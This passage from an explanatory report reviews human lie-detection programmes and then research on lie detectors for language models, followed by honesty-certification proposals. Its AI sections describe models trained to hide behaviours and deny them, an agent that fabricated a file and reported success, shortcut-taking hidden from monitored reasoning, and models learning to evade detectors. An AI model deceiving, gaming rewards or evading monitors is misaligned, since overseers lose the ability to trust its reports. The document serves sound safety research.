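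The highest of those figures came from Battelle, whose operators correctly judged 56 of 71 people. Excluding those 71 people from the totals leaves an accuracy of about 63 per cent for the soldiers, who were much more like the people who would use PCASS in Afghanistan. The retired officers' experience may explain the difference, but the mock crime was also different.

At these error rates, if ten of 1,000 applicants for work on a base were insurgents, about seven of them and about 161 innocent people would test red. Officials described PCASS as a first screening before a fuller interrogation. But according to Anthony Veney, who described its military use at the workshop, soldiers turned away applicants who tested red and ignored informants who did. They may therefore have ignored some true reports of bombs.

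Veney called PCASS "a godsend on the battlefield" and said it had helped identify people working for foreign intelligence services and extremist groups in Iraq. He thought a field test would be too dangerous. Scientists could not safely follow patrols, but the Army could have tested PCASS on Afghan volunteers inside a secure base, with interpreters and a mock crime. That would at least have shown whether results from American trainees applied to Afghans.

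Afghan forces later adopted PCASS. *Counterintelligence in Afghanistan* (Reis, 2020) reports that their intelligence units carried out more than 30,000 examinations between December 2012 and June 2016. As a result, more than 400 Afghans lost posts close to coalition troops. If innocent people had tested red as often as in the American experiments, there would have been almost 5,000 false alarms. Either red results were much rarer in Afghanistan or investigators cleared most of the people who tested red by other means. Investigators also searched phones for contacts, messages and locations, which could provide evidence independent of PCASS.

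Reis credits the programme with reducing insider attacks by Afghan soldiers or police on coalition troops. But the article does not compare similar units with and without PCASS, and troops also had other protective measures.

### Behaviour detection at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to spot dangerous passengers without attaching anything to them. Its officers watched airport queues for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception and gave passengers points for the signs they showed. A passenger with enough points was searched and casually questioned, and one with more points could be referred to the police. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger.

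TSA ran a pilot in 2003 and 2004 to find out whether airports could operate the programme, not whether it worked. TSA then expanded the programme from 42 airports in 2007 to 176 by 2012, with about 3,000 officers. By then it had cost about $900 million, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

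In 2010 GAO criticized TSA for expanding the programme before validating it. The next year the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published a validation study. It concluded that the officers were 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. High-risk passengers included those who carried false documents or were arrested by police.

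GAO's auditors obtained the data and found the comparison unfair. Passengers whom officers picked for their behaviour started the search with enough points to qualify for it, while those picked at random started with few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to meet the police and therefore to be arrested. The officers also knew who had been picked at random, and may have searched those passengers less carefully. At one airport, officers chose the "random" numbers by calling out whatever came to mind.

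GAO also looked at reviews covering more than 400 earlier studies, which had found that people judge deception from behaviour slightly better than chance at best. It also looked at a small study of a similar programme in another country, which first seemed to show that officers picked out suspicious passengers better than chance. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared those passengers with others who had similar physical attributes, and they concluded that profiling mostly explained the original result.

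TSA's officers did not apply the signs consistently either. Some referred no passengers in two years, while others referred as many as 26 for every 160 hours worked. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said colleagues could interpret some of the behaviours differently.

At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for searches and 8,700 of those to the police, who arrested 365 for reasons that included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared cash. TSA could not say whether any referral had led to a terrorist, because other agencies rarely told it how their investigations ended. An arrest on an old warrant does not show that officers can recognize an intention to attack an aircraft, though it may be worthwhile.

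Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding. Congress then withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. The auditors accepted three, which supported eight of the signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) concluded that the other 28 had no valid evidence behind them. That year TSA ended the separate programme and moved about 2,660 behaviour officers into ordinary passenger screening. TSA officials told GAO that the audit was one of several reasons for the cuts.

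### Brain scans and eye tracking

Lorne Semrau, who ran companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, faced trial in Tennessee for health care fraud. He hired a firm called Cephos to test whether he was lying, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. The first scan indicated that he was truthful about one set of charges, and the second that he was deceptive about another. Cephos attributed the deceptive result to tiredness, repeated the second test and got a truthful result.

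In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the defendant's brain scans. The judges applied the *Daubert* standard and noted that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. The firm's expert could say only that Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. Semrau had taken the tests without telling the prosecution, so he risked nothing if he failed. A police chief could have bought the same scans without having to answer these objections.

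Eye-tracking tests are mostly used outside courts. The American company Converus sells EyeDetect as a replacement for the polygraph and advertises it as the most accurate lie detector available. A person answers questions on a tablet while an infrared camera photographs the eye 60 times a second, and an algorithm gives a verdict. The test is based on the idea that lying takes more mental effort, which shows in the eyes. WIRED's *An Eye-Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future* describes a reporter's 15-minute demonstration, in which EyeDetect had to guess a number.

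Polygraph examiners have used a similar demonstration since Keeler's time. Even without trickery, guessing a number is easier than screening job applicants, because the software only has to pick the one right answer from a short list. Removing the examiner removes one source of bias, but truthful people can still fail because they are anxious. MIT Technology Review judged the psychology behind AI lie detectors in general to be even flimsier than the polygraph's, but found them spreading to places the polygraph had not reached, including loan applications and insurance claims.

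### iBorderCtrl

In 2016 the European Union began funding iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU. It received €4.5 million and planned trials at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would register beforehand and answer questions on camera. Software would look for 38 features, such as blinks and reddening, that the developers called "biomarkers of deceit". Border guards would question anyone the software flagged.

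The developers tested the deception software on 32 people acting as travellers. Some packed a suitcase with soap powder, which stood in for drugs, and lied about it. In each of nine rounds, the developers trained the software on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. On average, it was right about 76 per cent of the time for truthful people and 74 per cent for deceptive ones.

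Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik pointed out that these averages were unstable. Accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. With only nine liars and so much variation, the rough margin of error for the 74 per cent figure extends down to about 47 per cent, so the software may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to about 95 per cent when the same people appeared in both the training and test data, but software can achieve that by learning particular faces. The 86,586 video clips did not make up for the small sample, because they all came from the same 32 people.

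Even if the averages were right, most of the travellers the software flagged would be truthful. If 50 of 1,000 travellers lied, it would flag about 37 of them and 232 truthful people, so about one flagged traveller in seven would be a liar. If only one in 1,000 lied, about 0.3 per cent of those flagged would be liars. Border guards could clear many of the truthful people by interviewing them, but most of the interview time would go to honest travellers, even though the project was meant to save time.

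Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked the EU agency that managed the project's grant for documents including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld most of them, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency should have released the parts that revealed no commercial secrets, but let it withhold much of the rest. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. The project had ended in 2019, and the EU did not adopt its lie detector for general use at borders.

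### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies as high-risk, but does not ban, AI systems that police, immigration, asylum or border authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools". Other laws may still prohibit them. A polygraph whose charts a human examiner reads is not an AI system, so the Act does not cover it. The Act also bans most AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, which limits the use of AI to score job interviews.

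The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and developers of lie detectors for police and borders check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. A developer could therefore test a lie detector on a few dozen actors, as iBorderCtrl's developers did, and decide whether that was enough, though a regulator could later object. Developers register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

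These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the provisional deal behind the amendment, confirms that the later date covers law enforcement and border management.

### Why some devices survived their audits

Bad results were most likely to end a programme when one organization both paid for it and had to account for the money. Congress could pressure TSA through its budget, and the Pentagon and Britain's benefits department could each stop using voice analysis with a single decision. American police forces bought their analysers separately, for about the price of a used car, and no national body could make them stop. Nobody tested PCASS in the field, so there was no comparable audit and no evidence to weigh against soldiers'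 good experiences with it.

Some users also keep a device because they have nothing else. In the National Academies' *Looking to the Future*, another chapter of the workshop summary, the psychologist Robert Fein recalled a briefing on the 2003 polygraph review. An agitated audience member said that research had also found flaws in psychological tests, background investigations and interviews. "If you take the polygraph away, we've got nothing," he said. About a year and a half later, Fein heard one security agency after another report that it was using the polygraph as much as ever.

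Other negative findings never reach the people who could act on them. Paul Lehner of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organization, told the workshop about a small study suggesting that intelligence analysts were relying on badly mistaken ratings of their information. A new manager sent the study for review to the organization that produced the information. The senior expert there did not believe the results and never replied, so the study stayed unpublished. Lehner had seen much the same thing three times in six years. GAO, by contrast, could publish its airport findings over Homeland Security's objections because it worked for Congress.

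Susan Brandon, a Defense Intelligence Agency researcher, warned that when a bad tool is withdrawn, a worse one may take its place. PCASS took the place of voice stress analysis and did better in the laboratory. But Brandon thought a proper field test might show that cheaper methods worked at least as well. The Army had not compared PCASS with an ordinary interview by a soldier who had spent the week of PCASS training learning to question people instead.

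## Experiments on lie detectors for language models

Researchers who test lie detectors on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have some advantages over those who test them on people. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, record every number it computes while answering, and train copies of it to hide things. But they still need to know which answers were lies before they can count a detector's mistakes, and no physical test can show what a model believed the way a urine test can show drug use.

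### What counts as a lie

Most researchers say a model is lying only if it believes its statement is false, so a model that repeats a mistake from its training data isn't lying. They often treat whatever a model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie as its belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but the training might have changed its belief or produced a reflex with no belief behind it. The paper's definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, although the everyday meaning of lying usually does.

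Role-play complicates this definition. A model told to play a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, and people can disagree about whether it is lying or acting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as lying, because the statement contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could mislead a user just as badly.

Other researchers avoid the question of what a model believes by checking its report against a record of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents, models that carry out tasks using software such as email and shopping sites. This approach does not distinguish careless false reports from deliberate ones.

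### The main detectors

The simplest detector is a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie in the last message?" In another version, researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspicious answer. Software then compares the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to each one with the pattern that followed known lies.

A second model can also act as a judge, reading the transcript and rating how likely it is that the first model lied. Some judges also see the *chain of thought*, the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Powerful judges are expensive to run, and they work only if the text contains some sign of the lie.

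A probe instead uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many answers labelled honest or dishonest, then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for dishonest answers. They score a new answer by calculating the same weighted sum. A simple probe requires almost no extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But it shares the polygraph's basic limitation, because researchers infer lying from a pattern that accompanied lying in earlier examples.

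### AUROC and the choice of cut-off

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen lie will score higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, the same measure as the National Research Council's accuracy index. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing and means that the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

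Researchers can also fix the false-positive rate by setting the cut-off so that the detector flags, say, 1 per cent of honest answers, and then report the share of lies it catches. Some instead report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

Small decisions about the cut-off can greatly change the result. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported in 2025 that its probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the cut-off using individual pieces of text instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught in one role-playing set fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

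### How researchers establish what a model believes

To show that a model lied, researchers have to show what it believed, which is a kind of lie detection. They can therefore build tests only from lies that some method already detects, which leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions similarly leave out many undetected liars.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept that a model believes a fact if the fact is already in the conversation, if the model states it reliably once researchers remove the pressure to lie, or if it could not have completed its training without learning it. Evidence from the conversation is the easiest to check, but it doesn't help when a model denies having a hidden goal, because an honest model and a lying one can give the same denial.

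Many earlier test models may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they denied. One model, trained to treat every user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender, assumed that the user was a man 23 per cent of the time in new situations.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, each to show one of seven hidden behaviours and deny it. One model also treated the user as a woman. When it translated "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form and explained why in its chain of thought. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only test answers in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. This gave them better evidence of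 lying than earlier teams had, but this selection favours any judge that reads the chain of thought.

Asking a model to confess doesn't settle whether it is hiding something either. Many earlier experiments used the model Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which nobody had trained to hide anything, 22 questions about its objectives and training. It made four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective.

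### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on 31 models that they had instructed to lie about trivia. The detectors generally did better on more capable models. They did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, instructed to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
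|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained models, Apollo's probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four. But the researchers had set its cut-off using ordinary conversations, and at that cut-off it did hardly better than guessing. A developer who sets a cut-off the same way could make the same mistake without noticing, because lies told in real use are not labelled.

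A judge that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though the researchers' method of verifying beliefs gave it an advantage. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might be useful alongside other auditing methods.

### What the probes respond to

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies lying in its training examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on a small model by pairing statements of fact with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent.

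A probe trained with the usual instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer that the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, gave to a customer who asked about software problems on the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treated honesty as deceptive when the role called for a lie.

Across ten sets of lies, the best single probe raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they named 16 types of deception in advance, and the probe designed for each type beat the standard one for 12 of them. They advised organizations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and to use probes designed for those.

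Von Klinski and colleagues looked for misleading cues more directly. They collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, which responded both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on one of the models. But every false answer had followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction rather than the falsehood.

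The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same instruction. The AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. For a probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same question, it fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

Arguably, a character's false answer is not a lie, and a probe that ignores it has made no mistake. Another of their tests, in which the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, is harder to dismiss. The researchers compared the correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful, apparently because those answers were in the requested format. The probe that had performed so well in the role-play test scored 0.032.

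Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which obeying instructions conflicted with telling the truth. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test and a perfect 1 on the bracket test. They had designed it with such tests in mind, and they expect other misleading cues to remain.

The wording of an answer can also skew a probe's results. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined 190 replies in which a model said exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them, the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. They built a probe by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, adding the same denial after each. Like the concealed information test for people, the probe tests for knowledge rather than signs of lying. It separated false denials from honest ones on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

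### Probes for sabotage and hidden goals

The most favourable results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They trained more complex probes on 163,016 transcripts, far more varied than earlier training sets. They then gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a second task. After each step, they added a follow-up question and used a probe to judge whether the agent had begun the secret task.

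In one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best judge that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, where the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a judge did and cost much less to run. The probes kept improving with more training data, which suggests that earlier failures were partly due to small and narrow training sets.

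These results still come from agents that the researchers had told to misbehave, and they set each detector's cut-off using the same data they tested it on. For the longest tasks, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. Even a probe trained on very varied lies worked better when the question named the behaviour to detect, as Natarajan and colleagues had advised.

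Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues' models, and one of their own. On five of the eight models, their probe separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The larger training set probably helped, and so did removing ambiguous answers by keeping only lies that a judge had spotted in the chain of thought and honest denials that it had not flagged. But the probe added little on average. Its median AUROC was 0.908, against 0.913 for comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful.

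The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which is some evidence for their explanation. But if researchers can decide that a label is wrong whenever a detector's result doesn't match it, they can also explain away real failures.

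The model trained for the study recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users on the free plan. At a 2 per cent false-positive rate, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials made to business customers. It flagged only 2 per cent of the denials made to free users who asked about the same goal, so anyone who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing.

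### A high AUROC and many false alarms

Zhang and colleagues gave nine models everyday tasks with an added pressure, such as a broken file or a conflicting order. In one task, the agent had to forward a shipping label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user it was unreadable. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent that instead and reported success, and this agent received the higher score for completing the task. The judged rate of deception ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

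The researchers also trained a probe to detect false claims in these reports. Its AUROC was 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate it caught only 18.9 per cent of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8 per cent at a 2 per cent false-positive rate and all of them at 5 per cent. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including many that would flag far too much honest work to be usable. The percentages are rough because only 37 runs contained false claims.

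Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false alarms per turn, and a run averaged 16 turns. If each honest turn had an independent 2 per cent chance of setting off the probe, about 28 per cent of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one false alarm. The true figure may be lower, since false alarms probably cluster in certain runs. Google's Gemini models wrote the reports, but the researchers fed the transcripts into a different model and probed that model's activations. The probe may therefore have detected contradictions in the text rather than the act of lying.

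Suppose, more generously, that these rates applied to whole sessions, and that 100 of 100,000 sessions contained a lie:

| Honest sessions flagged | Lies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1 in 54 |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 1 in 36 |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 1 in 51 |

Most alarms are false because lies are rare, as with the ten spies among 10,000 employees. Moving from the 2 per cent cut-off to the 1 per cent one halves the false alarms but misses two-thirds of the lies that the first cut-off caught, so an even smaller share of the alarms is correct. If the 2 per cent false-alarm rate applied to each turn instead, and sessions had 16 independent turns, there would be about 27,600 false alarms.

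A company can cope with many false alarms if it has a good way to check them. It can compare an agent's report with the log of what the agent did, which is a better check than any polygraph examiner has. But when a model denies having a hidden goal, there may be no log to compare the denial with.

Other detectors also miss many lies when researchers allow few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on four models, using cut-offs that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers. No detector caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

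### Training against a detector

A developer might use a lie detector during training so that the finished model lies less, but the model could instead learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this on small models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They simulated human raters who preferred lies they had not noticed, and used a detector to warn the raters about some of the lies.

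The finished model's honesty depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. In one run the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and 8 per cent of the finished model's answers were lies. In another it caught 57 per cent, and 93 per cent of the finished model's answers were lies, nearly all of which scored below the detector's cut-off. Models also stayed more honest when training kept them close to an honest starting point or used a fixed set of answers. These rates apply to raters who reward undetected lies and might differ with other raters, but they show that training can improve a model's detector scores while making it less honest. Training can also expose a model to a detector's scores many thousands of times, while a spy may face only a few polygraph tests in a career.

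Google saw a related effect by accident in a small training run that was not part of any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

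In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The most accurate detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests of trained liars was a judge that read the chain of thought. Such a judge would have found less and less evidence of shortcuts as Google's run went on, though taking a shortcut is not the same as lying.

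## Proposals to certify AI honesty and what the polygraph's history says about them

An honesty certificate would be an assessor's formal statement that a model does not lie, or lies less often than a set limit. No organization appears to issue one, but researchers have proposed certificates for related qualities, such as truthfulness, and members of Congress want outsiders to evaluate the most powerful models.

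### Truthfulness instead of honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed two kinds of institution. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would judge individual statements afterwards if someone challenged them. Certification could be voluntary, or an app store or government could require it.

These bodies would judge whether a system's statements are true, not whether the system believes them. An assessor can check a statement against the world without deciding what it means for software to believe something. Evans and colleagues also noted that a model could meet an honesty standard by coming to believe a useful falsehood that its training rewards.

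No system is always right, so they would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", meaning claims that AI systems of the day should have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type. Evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems would each score the claim's accuracy. The claim would count as negligent if both scores fell below a set limit, which could rise as AI improved.

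This standard avoids the problem of belief only for statements about the outside world. When a model denies having a hidden goal, an assessor has to know the model's goals to judge whether the denial is true. Evans and colleagues suggested testing honesty as a supplement and thought future systems might allow some equivalent of a lie detector test.

They also pointed out that if one answer in 1,000 is negligently false, a certifier needs thousands of test questions to measure the rate. Software would have to ask most of them, and a model might then tell the truth to automated testers but lie to people.

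### Levels of assurance and the case for a certificate

Most of the 2026 proposals concern safety in general. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to check the leading AI companies' safety and security claims. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate models and could gain from more auditing. They define four levels of assurance, with very rough costs:

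| Level | Length | Auditors' access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Questions to the model, its written reasoning, some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models, records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
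| 4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The last column refers to concealment by the company, not by the model. An auditor could establish that a company had been completely open and still not know whether its model lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They considered the two highest levels infeasible in January 2026.

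*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, makes the commercial argument for certificates. Buyers cannot tell a careful developer from one that merely advertises care, so they discount both developers' claims. A developer that publishes its model's weaknesses also reveals them to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids those risks. An independent certificate could reward the careful developer. The paper compared existing AI governance schemes and found none that combined basic governance standards, independent evidence of good results and a signal that buyers could recognize.

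### What tests of behaviour can establish

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, only four of which were checked against the original legal texts. It argues that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while assessors mostly observe what models do in tests. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

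This is correct, but a goal that never affected a model's behaviour would do no harm. The danger is a model that behaves differently in tests and in use. Realistic tests and monitoring after release can therefore narrow the gap but cannot close it. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded claims, such as those about demographic bias.

In one proposed pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with an experiment that disables parts of the model, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and a probe. An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure computers and publish the outcome, even if the evidence failed to support the claim. The pilot covers only claims that a verifier can check on test cases, so certifying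 honesty would first require a collection of known lies.

Experiments can partly answer how much access to a model's internals an assessor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to recognize lies that four language models had told on instruction. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 with 3,000 example answers but no internal activations. It was 0.92 with only 100 examples and the activations of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. Deeper layers added very little on average.

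A developer worried about trade secrets might therefore be able to give a certifier one layer's activations instead of the whole model. But probes that used only the text scored 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for the next.

### Who would evaluate models under the US bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave evaluation to private verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. Three sponsors from each party introduced this version in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. A wider group of developers would also hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety rules. These auditors would need demonstrated competence, but the bill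 mentions no licence for them.

By early December, Congress had three serious AI bills to consider, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organizations. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether either bill would require verifiers to have a licence.

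The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, so private evaluators would not need licences. Its three sponsors published the plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology argued for government evaluators in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It reasoned that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, government could work faster and more independently than a new private industry. But it also warned that a requirement to assess every release is effective only if the agency has enough staff to keep up.

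Staffing is a problem for private auditors too. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues had estimated that specialist organizations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI safety.

These bills concern dangerous capabilities and safety practices, and none is described as creating a certificate of honesty. The July FRONTIER Act would, however, require developers to report some deception as an incident. This applies when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. State laws also cover such deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

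### Tested on some lies and used on others

Agencies used the polygraph for screening, although most of the evidence for it came from tests about specific incidents. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem with their probes. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds. On one new kind, in which models chose a wrong answer to avoid causing harm, probes for two models did no better than guessing. Giving the probes more training examples often made them worse on new kinds of lies.

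A certificate should therefore name the uses and kinds of lie that the assessor tested, and apply only to those. To certify a customer service agent, for example, an assessor should test it on customers' questions and on lies it might tell, such as falsely claiming to have issued a refund. Evans and colleagues suggested also checking the first few hundred real conversations after release, if the users agreed.

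### Independence from the method as well as the company

The Defense Department's polygraph school studied the technique it taught, and the American Polygraph Association judged which of its members' techniques were valid. Brundage and colleagues address a different conflict of interest, which comes from ties between auditors and the companies they audit. Under their proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audited, and people moving between the auditor and the company would have to wait before taking up certain work. An auditor could follow these rules and still depend on one lie detector for all its business, so people with no stake in the detector should decide whether it is good enough.

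Payment creates another conflict. The July FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to tie their yearly auditor's pay to its findings. But an auditor may still soften its conclusions to win the next contract or keep its access to models. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. They found too little evidence to recommend any one of these, but wanted progress by the end of 2026.

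Insurers have good reason to want accurate estimates of risks that lead to claims, but less reason to care about lies that victims never discover. A levy or public fund therefore seems better suited to funding honesty certificates.

State polygraph boards check examiners' training and conduct, but not whether the test works. An accreditation programme for AI auditors could repeat this mistake if it examined only the auditors' qualifications. Accreditors should approve the auditing method separately, and test auditors on models whose lies are already known to see whether the auditors find them.

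The July FRONTIER Act goes further than polygraph licensing. The department would have to find a verifier's methods adequate before licensing it, and revoke the licence if models it had verified failed to meet the safety standard. A verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. Fathom, which supports independent verification, praised the power to revoke licences when a verifier's work fails in practice. This power works best for failures that people notice, because a verifier that misses a subtle, profitable lie keeps its licence until someone else finds the lie.

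### Cut-offs, confessions and passes

The FBI set its polygraph cut-off mainly to avoid passing guilty people, and so failed many innocent ones. An assessor paid by an AI developer has an incentive to set a lenient cut-off, which would pass more dishonest systems. Someone independent should therefore set the cut-off before testing begins, and the certificate should state how often the test passes dishonest systems and how often it fails honest ones.

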